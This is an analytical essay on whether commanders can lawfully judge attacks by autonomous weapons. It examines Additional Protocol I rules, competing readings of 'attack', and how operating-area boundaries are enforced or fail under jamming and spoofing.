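# Can a commander understand the operating area of an autonomous weapon well enough to judge its use lawful?

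## Autonomous weapons and the law a commander must apply

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. States agreed in 1907 to limits on one simple kind, the sea mine that explodes on contact. Newer kinds fly and search for targets, and some reportedly recognise them with artificial intelligence. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers all of these weapons. Its rules apply to people, and the commander, meaning the person who plans or decides on an attack, is responsible for the attack's lawfulness.

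With a guided missile, the commander picks the target. If a scout has found a tank, for example, the commander knows where it stands and can ask what stands next to it, and the missile is aimed at that tank. With an autonomous weapon, the commander instead picks a target profile, an operating area and a period for which the weapon stays active. The target profile is a generalized pattern of sensor readings (shape, heat, radar signal, speed) that triggers a strike. The operating area is the space within which the weapon may search for and strike targets. Nobody picks the particular tank, which may not even have reached the area at activation, the last human act before the weapon can select and strike targets on its own.

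The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works to protect the victims of war and to develop the law that protects them. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a commander activating an autonomous weapon must therefore judge every strike it might make, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time during the period. The ICRC thinks a person can do this only under strict limits on the targets and the surroundings. How many of the weapons now in development a commander could lawfully use depends on whether the ICRC is right and how strict the limits would have to be.

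### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Congressional Research Service notes that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The working definitions are still similar. The ICRC defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses nearly the same words. It leaves out "lethal", which diplomats often add, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon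 systems* (2023). The revision expressly includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, if they can engage targets without the operator's approval.

These definitions depend on whether a person or the weapon determines which object to hit, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. An anti-vehicle mine qualifies because the passing vehicle sets it off. A missile that steers itself onto a tank the gunner has already chosen does not qualify, nor does a drone that only navigates by itself, or software that proposes targets to a human who then decides.

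Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on its orders. The Altius, made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission alone. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports, from a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, that an operator still approves each strike.

Just Security also describes a case in which it is unclear whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. The US directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and the drones start searching for single tanks nearby. The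 directive does not make clear whether the operator has still selected those tanks. But the drones are now matching a profile inside an area, so the commander has the same problem as with any autonomous weapon, however the directive classifies the drones.

### From activation to strike

Someone writes the target profile well before the mission. At activation, the commander, or an operator under the commander's orders, sets the area and period in which the weapon will operate and releases it. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, depending on the type. Software (or, in a simple mine, a mechanical fuse) checks whether the readings fit the profile. If they do, the weapon fires, detonates or dives. Nobody has to confirm the match, although on many systems an operator watching in real time can cancel the strike.

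A target profile describes sensor readings, and anything that produces those readings will trigger a strike. This matters much more for some targets than for others. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that targets a type of enemy submarine, and is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship, with one that targets utility trucks soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in similar trucks would match the second profile equally well.

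Errors can enter at every step. The profile may match civilian objects its designers did not think of. A sensor may work worse at night or in bad weather, the software may misjudge the readings, and the strike may miss a correctly identified target. The enemy also has reason to cause errors by hacking the weapon or feeding it false signals, which is why the ICRC regards these weapons as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

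Armed forces accept this for two advantages that Boulanin and colleagues identify: an autonomous weapon works where the operator has no communications link to it, and it reacts faster than a person. But the commander has to decide to use force earlier, based on assumptions about later circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues point out that whoever employs the weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place or moment of the strike.

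### The weapons already in service

Mines are the most familiar autonomous weapons. The ICRC's list also includes sensor-fused munitions, which fire when a sensor detects a target; close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships against incoming missiles; and active protection systems, which protect armoured vehicles against rockets and missiles. Some loitering munitions are autonomous weapons too. A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives at it. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack enemy radars in this way since the early 1990s.

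The evidence for newer cases is thinner. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly select and strike targets without an operator, but that claim comes from Russia's opponent in the war. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya hunting convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes.

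The ICRC describes the current use of autonomous weapons, other than mines, as fairly narrow. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, which are military objectives by their nature. Most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay fixed in one place, and human operators supervise almost all of the weapons in real time. Armed forces used mines with far less restraint, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

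The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty that would turn this practice into law, so it has an interest in presenting the practice as settled. It acknowledges, however, that the practice is changing. Armed forces are investing in swarms, in artificial intelligence for targeting, and in weapons that search for targets. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The negotiations in Geneva are moving more slowly. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument without deciding whether it will be binding, so for now a commander has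 to work with the general law.

### Four rules on attack

Most of that law stands in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that sets out the main rules on attacks. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules cover a ship's gun shooting at a missile as much as a drone hunting for tanks. (Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC dates it from activation.)

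The principle of distinction (Articles 48, 51(2) and 52) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may do so by its location, a hotel by its use while troops sleep in it, and a bridge by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it.

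For an autonomous weapon, it matters a great deal whether a target is a military objective by its nature or only by its use. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it is carrying them, which its heat and shape do not show. Tanks, warships and military radars do not change status in this way, although whether attacking them offers a definite military advantage still depends on the circumstances. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. In case of doubt, Article 52(3) presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian.

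Judging whether a person may lawfully be attacked is harder still. Article 50(1) presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, Article 51(3) removes civilians' protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Article 41 protects combatants who surrender or are defenceless because of wounds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

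Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit the weapon's effects as the Protocol requires. The ICRC applies this rule to a weapon sent to attack enemy troop carriers. In its view, activating the weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or does not know what else there might trigger them. Even a well-engineered weapon that is lawful to use over open sea may be unlawful to use over a motorway. Nor is a favourable weapons review, the legal examination a state makes of a new weapon before fielding it, enough to make an attack lawful, because the review covers the weapon's normal uses and the commander must judge the present one.

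The meaning of "specific" in this rule is disputed. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), which drew on proposals by states and a workshop with 27 legal experts, found that some read "a specific military objective" as allowing a class of targets, while others insist that with autonomous weapons it must mean one particular target. On the strict reading, hardly any weapon that searches for its targets would be lawful. That reading is hard to reconcile with how states treat anti-vehicle mines, which they have restricted but never generally banned, even though any vehicle that comes along can set one off.

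The proportionality rule (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) prohibits launching an attack on a lawful target when the expected incidental harm, meaning death, injury or damage to civilians and civilian objects, would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No formula converts harm into advantage. Both are forecasts, so whether civilians die does not by itself show whether the commander judged lawfully. An autonomous weapon makes both forecasts harder, because they depend on where and when the strike falls and who is nearby.

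Precautions in attack (Article 57) are duties of effort. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or minimize incidental harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. The article also requires a warning to civilians where circumstances permit. Once a weapon that nobody can recall is in the air, the commander can no longer carry out some of these duties. The ICRC denies that this excuses the commander. In its view, the rule may require using a different weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if that is feasible.

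Not every state has joined the Protocol. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Much of its content still binds them as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and needs no signature. The ICRC's study of customary law lists a counterpart to each of the four rules (Rules 1 and 7 on distinction, 11 to 13 on indiscriminate attacks, 14 on proportionality and 15 to 21 on precautions), though states may contest particular points in it. The Department of Defense also requires anyone who authorizes or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war. The disagreement with Washington is mostly about what the rules require.

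The deeper disagreement is about what the law requires of people. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the first, the law regulates effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the expected results are lawful. On the second, it also requires people to make the evaluations themselves. The ICRC takes the second view, relying partly on Article 57(2), which refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That phrase shows that the duty falls on people, but it does not obviously show that they may never use a machine to carry out part of it. The experts Bruun and colleagues consulted found nothing in treaty or custom that rules out such reliance, though they agreed that it has limits. Even the first reading relieves the commander of less than it might seem to, because someone must still anticipate the weapon's effects before activating it.

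### A mission to test the rules on

In a fictional example of the difficulty, a commander has one loitering munition and reason to believe that enemy armoured vehicles are moving somewhere in a 10 km by 10 km square of countryside. The commander sets the square as the operating area, gives the weapon a target profile for armoured vehicles, and activates it for two hours. If the weapon finds a match, it dives and destroys itself along with whatever it hits, so the mission can involve at most one strike. The square also has some civilian traffic. Enemy jamming may cut the weapon's radio link.

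The mission resembles present practice in that its targets, armoured vehicles, are military objectives by nature. It differs in that the weapon moves about, no barrier keeps civilians out, and the commander cannot count on being able to stop it. At activation, the commander knows the target profile, the square and the two-hour period, and has some idea of the traffic. The commander does not know which vehicle the weapon will strike, on which stretch of road, or who will be driving past at that moment.

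## What counts as one attack

The loitering munition in the fictional mission could strike only once, so it made no difference whether the commander counted activations or strikes. Suppose the commander instead has a reusable drone carrying five small guided munitions. The target profile (armoured vehicles), the 10 km by 10 km square and the two hours stay the same. But the drone can destroy up to five vehicles, perhaps half an hour and several kilometres apart.

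The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", so what the commander has to judge depends on whether an autonomous weapon's strikes count as one attack or several. The definition in Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I leaves open when an attack begins or ends and how many strikes it can contain.

### Three readings of "attack"

The ICRC separates the question of how many attacks take place from the question of when each begins. Lawyers can combine the answers in several ways, three of which matter here.

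Under what could be called the whole-mission reading, everything the weapon does from activation until it stops searching is a single attack. The United States leaned this way in a 2019 working paper quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, writing that a single firing "might only be one part of an 'attack'". But it added that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all, so it has not committed to the view that the attack starts at activation.

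On the trigger reading, each strike is a separate attack that begins only when a vehicle sets off the weapon. Supporters can appeal to a test that Boulanin and colleagues draw from the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which an attack begins once it directly endangers a person or object, but the test does not clearly favour them. A mine may directly endanger a driver only when the car comes near, or it may do so from the day soldiers lay it. A searching drone may endanger everyone in the square from the moment it starts comparing sensor readings with its target profile.

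The ICRC counts each instance in which a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as one attack, so two munitions fired together at the same tank are still one attack. It holds that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon. Humans must make the legal assessments, and they can only do so before activation because no human takes part in selecting targets afterward. The ICRC's second reason is that states have treated mines in much the same way. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

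The argument from human judgement proves less than it seems to, because Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack. Planning comes before the attack, so a commander would have to judge the strikes beforehand even if each attack began only at the trigger.

The mines analogy is better evidence, though it can be read in more than one way. Article 3(8) of the mines treaty copies part of the Additional Protocol's wording on indiscriminate attacks but replaces "indiscriminate attacks" with "indiscriminate use", which covers any placement of a mine that meets the criteria. Boulanin and colleagues infer that the drafters may have considered using a mine equivalent to attacking. One could also infer that the drafters avoided the word "attack" because they doubted that laying a mine counted as an attack. Either way, they required the person laying a mine to apply the rules when laying it, rather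 than when a vehicle drives over it.

Boulanin and colleagues see a possible exception for weapons activated outside the operating area that start searching only when they reach it. If the drone takes off an hour's flight away, refugees might enter the square during that hour. The commander could avoid the problem by having an operator switch on the search when the drone reaches the edge of the square. Switching it on would then count as the activation, because it would be the last human act before the drone can strike.

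### Five strikes in one square

On the whole-mission reading, the commander makes one judgement before activation, comparing all the incidental harm expected over the two hours with the advantage of destroying up to five vehicles. That judgement covers the mission until the drone runs out of munitions, stops searching or is deactivated, but the commander must still call off the rest if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. New orders complicate this, for example if an operator adds supply trucks to the target profile after the third strike. Boulanin and colleagues find it hard to tell in such cases whether a new attack has begun or the old one has resumed, which matters because a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment and a resumed one may not.

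The whole-mission reading also depends on the meaning of "specific", which Bruun and colleagues report is disputed. Five vehicles that nobody has yet found can be one specific objective only if a class of targets counts as a specific objective.

On the trigger reading there are up to five attacks, and nobody can predict when each will begin. Someone should judge each attack as it begins, against the advantage of destroying one vehicle. An operator watching the drone's video could do this. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drone would have to hold fire unless its software or the commander's earlier judgement could stand in for the operator. Some states think programmers can translate at least part of the legal assessment into technical indicators, and they could accept the software, but states that insist on human judgement could not. If the commander's earlier judgement is enough, the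 trigger reading has the same practical result as the ICRC's.

On the ICRC's reading, the commander makes up to five judgements before activation. Each strike must be lawful by itself, with the expected civilian harm normally weighed against the advantage of destroying a single vehicle. Oddly, this means nobody knows at activation how many attacks have begun. If the drone finds only two vehicles, there were two attacks, although the commander had to be satisfied that all five possible strikes would be lawful.

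Suppose the commander expects four strikes to hit vehicles in empty fields and the fifth to hit one beside a village shop, killing ten civilians. On the whole-mission reading, the commander weighs ten deaths against five vehicles, which some commanders might accept. On the other two readings, the commander weighs the same deaths against one vehicle, which is much harder to defend.

Pooling strikes does not always favour the attacker, because it adds up the harm as well as the advantage. If every strike would kill two civilians, ten deaths for five vehicles is the same ratio as two deaths for one. The whole-mission reading makes a difference when the strikes are unequal, because strikes that harm no civilians can then offset one that would be excessive on its own.

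### The advantage of an attack "as a whole"

Lawyers who agree that there are five attacks can still disagree about which advantage to weigh against the harm from each, a dispute older than the debate on autonomous weapons. The ICRC lists ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that want to assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". It cites the US Department of Defense's law of war manual for the same position.

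A good reason for the position is that some strikes make sense only as part of a plan. The ICRC's own example is a complex air attack on an enemy's air defences in which loitering munitions target the radars. One radar may be worth little, but destroying it may open the way for the aircraft that follow. The ICRC accepts that the commander may take this into account when judging each strike.

It sets two conditions, however. First, an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, a condition it bases on a 2017 report by a study group of the International Law Association. Second, the strikes must belong together, for example because they are meant to destroy a single composite objective. If they do not belong together, the commander has to weigh the advantage of each strike separately.

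Whether the drone's five strikes count as one attack depends on what the commander knows about the enemy. If scouts have seen a tank company gathering for a counter-attack, each strike weakens that counter-attack, and the commander can reasonably value the strike by that effect. If the commander has only heard that there are armoured vehicles in the area, the vehicles may be unrelated, even if they all fall inside one square drawn on a map.

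The size of the square can still affect the outcome on a broad reading. Suppose that a village covers 4 of the 100 square kilometres and that armoured vehicles are equally likely to be anywhere in the square. Each strike then has a 4% chance of falling in the village, and over five strikes the commander should expect 0.2 to fall there. Widening the square to 20 km by 20 km, with only empty countryside added, lowers the chance for each strike to 1% and the expected number of strikes in the village to 0.05. Total expected harm falls to a quarter, even though a strike in the village would still kill as many people as before. If the commander compares that total with the advantage of destroying five vehicles, a mission that was disproportionate in the small square may be judged proportionate in the large one.

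The ICRC also demands that every possible strike be lawful, wherever in the area it happens. A commander therefore cannot justify strikes in a village by adding land to the area to lower the average expected harm. Adding land can only add places where a strike might be unlawful. Counting each strike as a separate attack would not be enough to rule out such averaging, because the commander could still average the harm of each strike over all the places where it might fall.

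Supporters of a broad reading can object that the proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, and that unlikely harm should count for less. A pilot who bombs a tank does not have to show that every possible miss would be lawful. This is a fair point about accidents, but a drone that hits a tank in the village has done what the commander sent it to do, and the commander could have left the village out of the operating area.

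### Separate targets in one town

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I, the ban on area bombardment, directly restricts pooling in towns. It classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if the attacker treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. If a town has a barracks at one end and an ammunition depot at the other, the attacker may aim at the barracks and at the depot, but may not treat the town as the target and bomb everything in between.

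Boulanin and colleagues leave open two answers to what the rule means for an autonomous weapon. The rule might prohibit programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets or locations in one mission without further authorization or guidance from the user. In a town, the operating area would then be limited to the surroundings of one objective. Or the rule might allow the weapon to attack different targets as long as they are part of a larger, identifiable and coherent objective, in which case the area could be as large as that objective.

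The case for a cap is that Article 51(5)(a) is meant to stop attackers from replacing a judgement about particular targets with a judgement about a district, and a commander who activates a weapon over a whole town might be doing that. States also wrote the rule into the 1996 treaty on mines, which wait for their targets as other autonomous weapons do, so they evidently did not think it applied only to bombers. According to Boulanin and colleagues, however, some states are willing to define a military objective by geography, presuming that any person or object inside a zone of heavy fighting (a "kill box") is a lawful target. Applying that presumption to part of a town would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

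But the article applies only where civilians are concentrated, which leaves out most of the fictional square. It also specifies no distances. A military base several kilometres across can be a single objective, while two tanks at opposite ends of a market square may be two separate ones. And the main harm in area bombardment is the destruction of what lies between the targets, which a drone does not cause when it hits one tank and then another with small warheads.

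These objections seem decisive against reading a maximum size into the article. The article still makes the whole-mission reading hard to defend in a town, because a commander who describes all the strikes on vehicles there as one attack on "the enemy's armour" comes close to what it forbids. On the ICRC's reading, each strike is a separate attack on one vehicle, so the commander is not combining targets. The article then prohibits little, and the limits on the area have to come from the other rules.

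### Does an attack have a maximum size?

Some campaigners and scholars think that the legal concept of an attack limits how far and how long an autonomous weapon may operate. Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the Protocol's article on weapons reviews, has argued this for more than a decade. In remarks at a CCW meeting, Article 36 (2015) accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but maintained that it "must be bounded in time and space", tightly enough for a commander to gather and assess the information that a legal judgement requires.

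Richard Moyes explained the reasoning a year later in Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). The law requires a human judgement on each attack, but armed forces plan at several levels, from a local skirmish up to overall strategy. If a commander could call a large operation one attack, they might approve it based on its broad outcome, even though some of its strikes would be unlawful if judged separately. The judgement therefore has to be made at the most local level, and a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new judgement. Moyes worries that autonomous weapons will lead states to stretch the word "attack" until this requirement means nothing. He thinks weapons reviews would not catch the problem because the reviewers would be applying the stretched rules.

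Article 36 and the ICRC both want a treaty, but they use the word "attack" in incompatible ways. If the ICRC's way of counting attacks were combined with Moyes's demand for a new judgement before each one, the five-strike drone would be unlawful even over an empty desert, unless a judgement made in advance counted as new. Moyes avoids this by allowing several strikes in one attack, and the ICRC by allowing the commander to judge several attacks in advance.

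In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that counting each shot as an attack rules out autonomous weapons altogether, while counting each activation permits extensive autonomous activity, and that neither fits the principles and practice of targeting. (The ICRC's position suggests that counting each shot rules the weapons out only if nobody may judge several attacks in advance.) Kwik seeks a middle position by grouping strikes according to how close together they are in time and space, depending on the context. The grouping determines how often the commander must verify targets again or consider cancelling, and which strikes the commander may weigh together for proportionality.

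Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates the method. At noon a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander activates it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting shots gives 13 attacks, counting targets gives eight, and counting activations gives two. Kwik's method gives five. The institute leaves readers to work out why, but presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks were close together, and the four tanks on different roads count as one each.

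In the fictional mission, hitting two vehicles within a minute on the same stretch of road would probably count as one attack. Hitting a third vehicle an hour later and 7 km away would be another, and the commander would again have a duty to verify the target or cancel the attack. If jamming had cut the link by then, the commander could do neither. The method therefore seems to limit a drone that is out of contact to one cluster of strikes, a much tighter limit than two hours and 100 square kilometres.

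An obvious objection to all these proposals is that the law contains no such measure. Boulanin and colleagues found that states had said little about how far a weapon may travel as part of an attack or how large the target area may be, and that they broadly accepted deciding case by case. Moyes himself concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit.

In another essay, Article 36's *Autonomous weapons*, Moyes explains why he expects the limits to loosen. If it is certain that everyone in a building is an enemy combatant, it would be hard to call it unlawful to send in a weapon that attacks only inside that building and soon shuts down. But once armed forces accept weapons in small areas, Moyes sees no clear ground for stopping the areas from growing. Armed forces could stop wherever there is any risk to civilians, but the proportionality rule accepts some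 civilian harm, and the CCW's rules on mines did not require that civilians be free of all risk. Moyes also knew of no state that refused to use sensor-fused munitions wherever civilian objects might trigger them. That leaves an assurance that the commander has weighed each case carefully, which outsiders can hardly check.

Moyes fears that the area covered by one attack will grow, and he offers this as a reason for an explicit ban. The same fear counts against his claim that the word "attack" sets a usable limit, because such a limit would prevent that growth. He is right that an attack needs a boundary, since otherwise the commander would have nothing definite to judge. But an attack covering a hundred square kilometres of empty desert for two hours has a boundary too, and his argument excludes it only if the commander cannot find out what is there.

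## The operating area: boundary, duration and contents

To keep the drone from striking in the village, the commander has to draw a line around it, and some mechanism in the weapon must stop it from striking across that line. The line must also run far enough from the houses that an explosion on the permitted side does not reach them. The commander still has to consider who will drive through the other 96 square kilometres in two hours.

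Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, accept that limits on area and duration can help a commander judge an attack. They name no maximum, because what the law permits depends on the weapon and where it operates. The commander needs to know how many civilians and civilian objects might trigger the weapon while it is active, which depends only partly on the size of the area.

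### Four areas on one map

An autonomous weapon has at least four areas. The flight area is everywhere it may fly, including the route from the launch site. The search area is the ground its sensors examine for objects that match the target profile. The strike area is where it may hit those objects. The effects area is wherever blast, fragments or debris from a strike can do harm, so it normally extends beyond the strike area. The term "operating area" covers both searching and striking, which causes no confusion as long as both happen in the same place.

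The area an autonomous weapon searches can extend beyond the area it is allowed to strike. The best documented case is HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radar signals. (Whether HARM counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the mission, since the pilot may already have picked the radar.) *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, a release by the US Naval Air Systems Command, describes an upgrade that lets crews enter "missile impact zones", in which the missile may destroy radars, and separate "zones of exclusion", which it may not even search. In a test firing, the missile identified a target outside its impact zone, where it could search but not strike, then switched to another target inside the zone and came down there.

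AFCEA's *Smart Missile Ready for Action*, an article from a US military electronics association, describes a later version that accepts up to 25 exclusion zones for each region in its memory. In the article's example, the missile attacks targets on one side of a road and avoids a hospital on the other. But its 150-pound (68 kg) warhead scatters fragments over an area, so the missile could land on the correct side of the road and still hurt people in the hospital. NAVAIR considered its test a success partly because the missile passed within the warhead's lethal radius of the simulated radar, and anyone else within that radius would have been in danger too.

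A reviewer who confuses the areas can easily approve the wrong thing. Suppose the plan for the fictional mission has a single entry for the area, "10 km by 10 km, village excluded". The loitering munition takes off 15 km away and flies over a town on its way. Its camera can pick out vehicles 2 km off, and its fragments can injure people 100 m from the impact. (These figures, like all those for the mission, are invented.)

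The munition may strike an armoured vehicle 30 m outside the village boundary, next to the outermost houses, but a reviewer who reads the entry as the effects area will conclude that the villagers are safe. The commander should have drawn the exclusion zone at least 100 m further out, with an added margin in case the munition misses. For a village 2 km across, an extra 100 m on every side removes only 0.84 square kilometres from the strike area, so the mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it.

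A reviewer who reads the entry as the search area will make a different mistake, because when the munition is at the edge of the square, its camera sees vehicles up to 2 km outside it, perhaps on a motorway. This does no harm if the software rejects targets outside the strike area and keeps checking until impact. An armoured vehicle moving at 60 km/h covers about 330 m during a 20-second dive. If the software checks the vehicle's position only when it selects the target, the munition could follow the vehicle out of the square or into the village.

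Confusing these areas can also make a reviewer too strict. They might reject the mission because of the town under the flight path, although a munition that has not yet begun to search cannot select a target there. It could still crash on the town, as any armed aircraft could. One proposed treaty rule would confine autonomous weapons to a "defined perimeter". Such a rule would have to specify which of the four areas the perimeter encloses.

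### How a boundary holds, and how it fails

Programmed coordinates give the most precise boundary. The weapon's computer repeatedly estimates the positions of the weapon and any object it has found, and compares both with a stored map of where the weapon may strike. It usually estimates the weapon's position by combining satellite navigation with inertial navigation, which uses measurements of the weapon's turns and accelerations to calculate how far it has travelled.

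FlightGlobal reports that the HARM upgrade uses both methods to keep the missile out of exclusion zones even if the target radar switches off or a decoy switches on. In one test the missile reached its target despite a decoy transmitter inside an exclusion zone. AFCEA adds that if the radar falls silent, the missile can go on to an alternate target that the crew loaded beforehand. These accounts come from the manufacturer and the military programme and describe tests prepared in advance, so although they are good evidence that the function exists, they are weak evidence of how often it would fail in war. A stored boundary also cannot correct for a planner entering the wrong coordinates.

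An enemy can also interfere with the weapon's estimate of its position. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one.

When the enemy jams the signal, the weapon can fall back on inertial navigation, but its position error then grows with time. If the error grows by 1 km per hour and the jamming lasts for the full two hours, the munition may end up 2 km from its estimated position. To be sure that it stays inside the 10 km square, the commander would have to program only the inner 6 km by 6 km. The village's exclusion zone would also need an extra 2 km on every side, which would widen it from 2 km across to 6 km across. If the village were in the middle of the square, the weapon would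 have no area left to search.

The commander could avoid this by having the munition stop searching after, say, ten minutes without a satellite signal, when the error would still be under 200 m. But the enemy could then stop the mission with a jammer.

Spoofing is more dangerous because the computer may not detect it. Suppose false signals place the munition 3 km west of its true position. It will then search a square 3 km too far east, with 30 of its 100 square kilometres outside the boundary. The exclusion zone shifts with the square. The real village, only 2 km across, now lies entirely in an area the computer treats as open countryside, so the commander's exclusion zone no longer protects it.

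A second, independent source of position can expose a false satellite signal. Northrop Grumman's *AARGM Datasheet* attributes the control that AARGM, a missile developed from HARM, has over its impact zone to satellite and inertial navigation aided by a database of terrain heights. If the sources disagree sharply, the software can reject the satellite signal. But inertial navigation drifts even without interference, so a spoofer who shifts the signal slowly may keep the disagreement too small to stand out.

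Range and fuel limit a weapon without relying on electronics, so an enemy cannot remove these limits by jamming. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes an article by Shelby Smith that describes such limits as a possible model. The Harpy NG, a version of Israel's Harpy, can stay up for as long as nine hours over an area that a person has designated. Smith suggests that such weapons keep an element of control without human monitoring because their range has set limits.

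That element is small if range is the only limit. Deagel's *Mini Harpy*, an entry in a trade database, lists a smaller relative of the Harpy with a range of 100 km and a flight time of more than two hours. A circle of that radius covers about 31,000 square kilometres, over 300 times the area of the fictional square. Range can serve as an outer limit at sea or in a desert, but it cannot keep a weapon out of a village. A weapon that runs out of fuel also still comes down somewhere with its warhead.

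A timer ends the search after a set period wherever the weapon is, so it still works when the enemy has falsified the position. It doesn't limit where the weapon goes, so a munition that is 3 km off course stays dangerous there until the time runs out. A late launch can also undo the commander's judgement even when the timer works. If the two hours start when the munition reaches the square, and the launch slips from noon to four o'clock, the munition searches in evening traffic rather than the midday traffic the commander had in mind.

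Self-destruction keeps a weapon that has found no target from lying armed in a field. The explosion has its own effects area, so the commander has to choose where it happens, but a spoofed munition may self-destruct somewhere else. The mechanism can also fail and leave a live warhead on the ground.

Recalling the weapon requires an operator, a working link and enough time. FlightGlobal describes the Harop, a larger version of the Harpy, as having a satellite data link through which an operator can select targets throughout its six-hour flight. The operator may also be able to stop a strike. In the fictional mission, though, the enemy may be jamming the radio link as well as the satellite signal, so recall could fail at the same time as the coordinates become unreliable. Even with a good link, the operator has only the 20 seconds of the dive to notice that the vehicle is a school bus. In their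 2020 study, Boulanin and colleagues consider human supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable surroundings, which is hard to reconcile with sending a weapon where the link may fail.

Armed forces can also write the boundary into policy. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for measures that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or obtain further input from the operator. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that this version added the geographic limit to the original's time limit and replaced the stricter "ensure" with "sufficient confidence".

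The duty to break off helps only when the weapon can detect that something is wrong. Loss of the satellite signal is easy to detect. If the signal is spoofed, however, the weapon's computer still places it inside the area, so the condition for breaking off is never met, and a weapon without a link cannot check with a human. The directive may also have changed. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

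No single method is reliable, so it makes sense to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Satellite coordinates and a timer make a better pair than satellite coordinates and a radio link, because an enemy may be able to jam both the satellite signal and the radio link.

### What passes through the area

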